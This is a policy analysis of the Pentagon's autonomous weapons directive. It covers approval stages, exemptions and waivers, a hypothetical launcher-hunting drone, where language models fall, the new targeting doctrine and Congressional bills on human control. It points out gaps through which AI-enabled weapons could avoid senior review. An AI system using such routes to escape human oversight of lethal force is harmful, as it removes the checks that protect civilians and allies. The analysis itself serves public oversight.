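Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs realistic tests and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review at two stages, and at each stage three top officials must approve the weapon. Two of the three are the same both times. The first approval comes before formal development, when early design work ends and full engineering begins. The second comes before fielding. The Department of Defense's text sets out who approves and what they have to confirm:

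| Stage | Who must approve | Main things they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgment, keeps to a set time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. There is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. |
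| Before fielding | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Realistic tests show that the weapon works and that trained operators can use it lawfully. Engineers can reprogram it quickly, someone will monitor it, and the legal review is complete. |

Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, can therefore stop a weapon from entering development but has no vote on fielding it.

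Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on deployment, again by firing only at objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming a drone's radio

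The review is therefore aimed mainly at weapons that choose their own targets and either attack or can fire at people.

Any of the four officials in the table can ask the deputy secretary, currently Feinberg, to waive the review in a case of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The weapon would still have to be tested and allow for appropriate human judgment, but no senior Pentagon official would have to confirm that the tests were good enough.

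The Pentagon has said little about how it uses the directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules.

### An imagined drone that hunts missile launchers

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that can attack mobile missile launchers after jamming has cut its radio link. A commander gives it an area ten kilometres square and a limit of two hours. The drone searches the area, works out which vehicles are launchers and dives on them. It would go through the directive roughly like this:

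1. Classification: the commander chooses an area and a type of target, but no particular launcher. Under the directive, a type of target is too broad to count as a group that an operator has selected, so the drone selects its own targets and is autonomous. It attacks rather than defends, so none of the exemptions apply. If the Air Force is unsure, a working group from the relevant Pentagon offices can advise it.
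2. First approval: the three officials check the design. The drone must break off or ask for instructions if it can't finish within its area and time limit, and with no radio link it can only break off. The officials also look at how the design protects other vehicles, such as fuel trucks, and whether the test plan includes enemy countermeasures, such as decoys.
3. Testing: the Air Force tries the drone against a realistic opponent, and looks for behaviour that nobody designed.
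4. Second approval: the officials look at the results, the training and the plan for monitoring the drone in service.
5. Later changes: the Air Force decides to use the drone in a city instead of a desert, or to install new recognition software. If the change is substantial enough to take the drone outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

The last step is probably the hardest to apply to AI. The directive doesn't define a "substantial" change, and a developer may update the software every few weeks. Requiring six signatures for each update would soon leave the drone out of date, but if no update needed approval, the drone in use would soon differ from the one the officials approved.

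A small design change would avoid the senior review. The drone would be semi-autonomous if its only mode required an operator to pick each launcher on a screen before it attacked. The Air Force could also lend the autonomous version to a unit for an exercise without the second approval, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The current text therefore allows a fair amount of Hegseth's "continuous field experimentation", as long as nobody uses the drone in an actual operation.

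### Where a language model fits

A language model can help attack the same launcher and never come near this process. What matters is whether the model is part of a weapon and whether a person still selects the target. On a straightforward reading of the directive's definitions, there are three cases:

| What the model does | How the directive would probably treat it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
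| Ranks possible launchers for a headquarters, where an officer picks one and orders a strike | Not a weapon system, so outside the directive | No |
| Runs in a drone's control station and suggests launchers to the operator, who picks one | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No, but the weapon's tests apply |
| Assigns drones to launchers, which they attack without further approval | Part of an autonomous weapon | Yes |

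The first two models could give the same advice and make the same mistakes. The second would go through realistic trials as part of the drone, but the directive doesn't require any for the first. Claude's reported work in the war with Iran belongs in the first row.

One reason for the directive to exclude programs that only inform a strike is that the person who picks the target can catch a mistake. Another is that a directive covering every program with some influence on a strike would also cover weather forecasts. But the less chance the person has to check the target, the weaker the first reason becomes.

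### The revision that hasn't appeared

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and it also calls for a review of the directive every year.

The White House text barely specifies what should change. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and "rigorous" testing, so Hegseth could cite it to justify loosening or tightening the directive.

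No revised directive was public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have changed the policy without announcing it. An unannounced change is less likely, because the Pentagon published and announced the 2023 version, and the law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. Nobody on those committees has publicly mentioned such a notice.

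Some of the new rules may never be public. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. He told Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to draw up standard methods for testing national security AI by early October, and to publish them only "where appropriate".

### The new targeting doctrine

In April the Pentagon approved, without telling the public, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg News obtained the document in June, and NDTV carried the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document isn't classified, but the latest version available to the public dates from 2018.

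A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is usually described as moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The chapter says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't supply.

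Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice, while the chapter is about the future. Doctrine also guides commanders but does not override a directive, so the launcher-hunting drone would still need the same approvals.

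The chapter still matters because staff officers learn how to run a targeting process from documents like this one. It also makes Bradley's and Cooper's promises that humans will "always" decide look more like descriptions of current practice. The Joint Staff called the AI chapter and the added material on reducing civilian harm key updates, and said the revision had taken several years, so Hegseth's January strategy can't be the only reason for the revision.

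### What the new directive should say

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update would weaken tests and human control, and he asked six sets of questions, with a deadline of June 26. They covered:

- how the directive will prevent friendly fire, including from the recommendations of decision-support systems
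- whether adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against hosting US forces
- how the Pentagon will stop enemies from tricking a weapon into causing such an accident
- what protects civilians in the countries that host US forces
- whether allies know about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory
- which staff are responsible for reducing civilian harm from these systems

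Most of this argument for safeguards is about American military power, and someone with Hegseth's priorities could accept it. The United States needs allies to let it use bases and fly over their territory. If an autonomous drone launched from a base in the Gulf hit a nearby village, the host government might close the base, and an enemy who understood the drone's software could try to bring that about. Gallego told NOTUS the following week that Hegseth's office hadn't replied.

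In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande propose a much broader definition, under which an autonomous weapon system is any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as software that commands one. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and call for experiments with autonomy now, in training and exercises. They don't want to slow the military down.

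Their proposed definition still requires a system to select *and* engage, so it would cover the third model in the table above but not the first. But they also write that any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill" would fall under the directive. That would cover the first model too, and perhaps an agent that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. A handful of very senior officials couldn't review all of that software, so most of it would need a quicker kind of review.

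A Just Security contributor thinks the directive needs clearer definitions, not an overhaul. The contributor first asks the Pentagon to explain how tightly defined a "specific target group" must be. The directive partly answers this by ruling out general classes and types, so "any armoured vehicle" wouldn't qualify. But it doesn't cover a valid group that breaks up, such as the essay's example of tanks that scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hit an unlawful target, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original group is responsible.

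The second request is for wording that settles where AI agents belong. The company Scale AI, for example, describes "agentic warfare", in which agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. With clearer wording, an officer would know which of these tools need a weapons review, but the change wouldn't by itself add safeguards on the tools it left out.

Michael Horowitz, who led the update of the directive in 2022, is less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that his team wrote the current version to adapt to new technology. He thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

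### What Congress already requires

For now, Congress mostly receives information. Since last year's defence act, the secretary has had to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days of issuing it. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires each notice to include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The duty also applies to "any successor directive", so Hegseth can't avoid it by replacing Directive 3000.09 with a policy under another name.

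The notice may come too late to affect anything. If Feinberg had waived the review for a new weapon on the first day of the war with Iran, the Pentagon could have used the weapon for four weeks before it had to tell Congress.

The law also has a larger gap, because it applies only when a weapon needs a review and doesn't get one. If the new directive exempted a whole class of attack drones from review, the Pentagon would have to report that change once and would then have no waivers to report. The drones might still appear in the yearly report on autonomous weapons, which must now also cover legal reviews.

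### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would go much further. Its text largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Liang reports that the committee's Republican majority put the language into its base draft, so the proposals aren't purely Democratic.

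Coons and Reed (2026) accept much of Hegseth's case in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*. They write that the threat from China and Russia "demands speed", but that speed "must be matched with care". Their bill would have required human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). That is close to Amodei's position on autonomous weapons, since he also objected mainly that today's AI is not reliable enough.

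Under the committee's text, commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The Pentagon would also have to:

- let human operators supervise a system and stop it, with a fail-safe that returns it to manual control
- give those operators enough data to monitor it
- keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target
- follow the directive's review process, which would become law
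- collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place

The records could be the most useful part, because they would allow checks that nobody outside the Pentagon can make now. Investigators looking into a strike like the one on the school in Minab could see what the software displayed and why, and analysts could work out how often people reject the software's proposals.

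The Senate text's rule on supervision might be the hardest for the hypothetical drone to meet. The drone attacks after losing its radio link, so nobody can supervise it or take back control during the attack. A timer that ends the mission might count as a way to stop the drone. If it doesn't, the rule is stricter than the directive and would prohibit the kind of autonomy that has been most useful against jamming in Ukraine.

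The text would also bar the military from using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to forbid as well. The military could use AI to plan attacks or apply lethal force only with "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a further ban, on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. NOTUS describes it more narrowly, as protecting "constitutionally protected groups or individuals", and Liang finds it less specific than what other Democratic senators proposed. If the broad reading is right, the ban would give Anthropic much of what it wanted from its contract, because "any lawful use" would no longer include that kind of surveillance.

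The text would do less to support Anthropic's other limit. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write that Kelly's measure would effectively override Trump's order by keeping humans in the kill chain. That seems too strong, because the measure would write the directive's standard into law, and the directive allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A future secretary couldn't drop the review of these weapons but could still approve them.

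The committee made the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions. Hegseth cut the director's office to 30 civilian posts in 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have to do more testing with fewer people.

### The House version

The House Armed Services Committee's bill would address the problem of scope more directly by having the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." The directive would then apply to the model that ranks launchers in a headquarters.

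But the bill is less specific about what the rules should require. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that the House draft didn't strengthen human control over autonomous weapons. The group's president and two allies had asked both committees for such language in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Carson, Steinhauser and Beall, 2026).

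| Subject | House | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Software that only advises | Brings it under the directive | Requires human judgment when AI helps plan attacks |
| Human control of weapons | Adds little | Supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Learning from failures | A programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A central record that includes near misses |
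| Faster adoption | A framework for deploying new models rapidly | A system for using AI agents "at scale and speed" |

MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes the House framework for new models, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes the Senate plan for agents. Both chambers want the military to adopt AI faster, so neither bill rejects Hegseth's strategy. The bills also fit together well, and a final version could combine the House's scope with the Senate's standards, although negotiators could just as easily keep the weaker part of each.

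### Where the defence bill stands

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, which is why members attach many other proposals to it. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, with six Democrats in favour, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, the Senate had tried to open debate on its own version, but the motion failed because it received 50 votes to 46 and needed 60 in favour.

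Senate Democrats voted against taking up the bill because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget; AI had little to do with it. Kelly had already voted against the bill in committee for similar reasons, even though it contained his own measure. The AI rules that Democrats wrote have therefore been held up for months in a bill that most Democrats oppose.

Congress had not passed a final version of the defence bill by early December. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said in November that he expected the bill and the military's spending for the year to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Government funding runs out after December 11. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that negotiators were discussing stopgap funding into late March, and that Democrats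 wanted the measure to restrict offensive operations against Iran. If the defence bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, it expires and members have to start again.

The Pentagon isn't waiting for Congress to act on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders wrote in a November 30 memo that if Congress passes no legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

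### What Democratic majorities could change

Oversight would change most quickly from January. Democrats have promised "intense" scrutiny of the Pentagon, including its contracts from the past two years, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Committee chairs choose hearing topics and can issue subpoenas. They could ask why the directive is late, whether Feinberg has granted any waivers, and what the Minab investigators found. They could also demand the contracts that the Pentagon has withheld from Warren.

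The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice to lead the new command by January 7, and that officer will need Senate confirmation. Senators could ask the nominee to promise publicly either not to seek waivers or to report them sooner than the law requires.

Passing new laws would be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in January 2021, but with many Republican votes. Reed is in line to chair the committee, so his text would be the natural starting point for next year's bill, and Democrats could add Gillibrand's ban or tighter limits on surveillance. But rules that Republicans have already accepted in committee have a much better chance than new ones that only Democrats support.

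Democrats are also unlikely to ban autonomous weapons. Coons and Reed want the military to move quickly, and the committee text based on their bill largely endorses such weapons.

### Law or policy

The main advantage of a law is that the Pentagon can't drop it. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, Feinberg can waive the senior review, and Hegseth can rewrite the whole directive. If Congress put the review into law, they would need its agreement to waive or remove the review, except where the law allowed waivers. A law is also public. The targeting doctrine shows how easily an important policy can change without voters or most members of Congress knowing.

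The usual objection to putting these rules into law is that technology moves too fast. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. Congress would also be slow to correct a mistake. A dispute about Iran has held up the AI rules in this year's bill since July. If Congress had written the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon into law, the law would now cover drones closely but leave out language models that help choose targets, and fixing it would take both chambers and the president.

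But the Pentagon's own policy has the same gap, which the Pentagon could have closed at any time. It took more than ten years to replace the 2012 directive and has now missed the first deadline for replacing the 2023 one. The flexibility to revise its policy is worth much less if the Pentagon doesn't use it. Trump's order for a yearly review could help if the Pentagon complies.

The Senate text would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute without explaining what that judgment involves, so a defense secretary could still decide what is appropriate. Even as permanent law, it would give Congress stronger grounds to object but little more control.

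Requirements to take specific actions would probably stay useful longer than technical definitions. A rule that the Pentagon must record why it selected each target would work as well for a language model as for a drone's camera, and an inspector could check whether the record exists. Requirements to report near misses and to name the officials who must approve a weapon would have the same advantages. Congress could put these requirements into law and leave the technical definitions to a directive that the Pentagon reviews every year. It would also have to set a minimum list of systems that always need review, because a defense secretary could otherwise make the law meaningless by narrowing the definitions.
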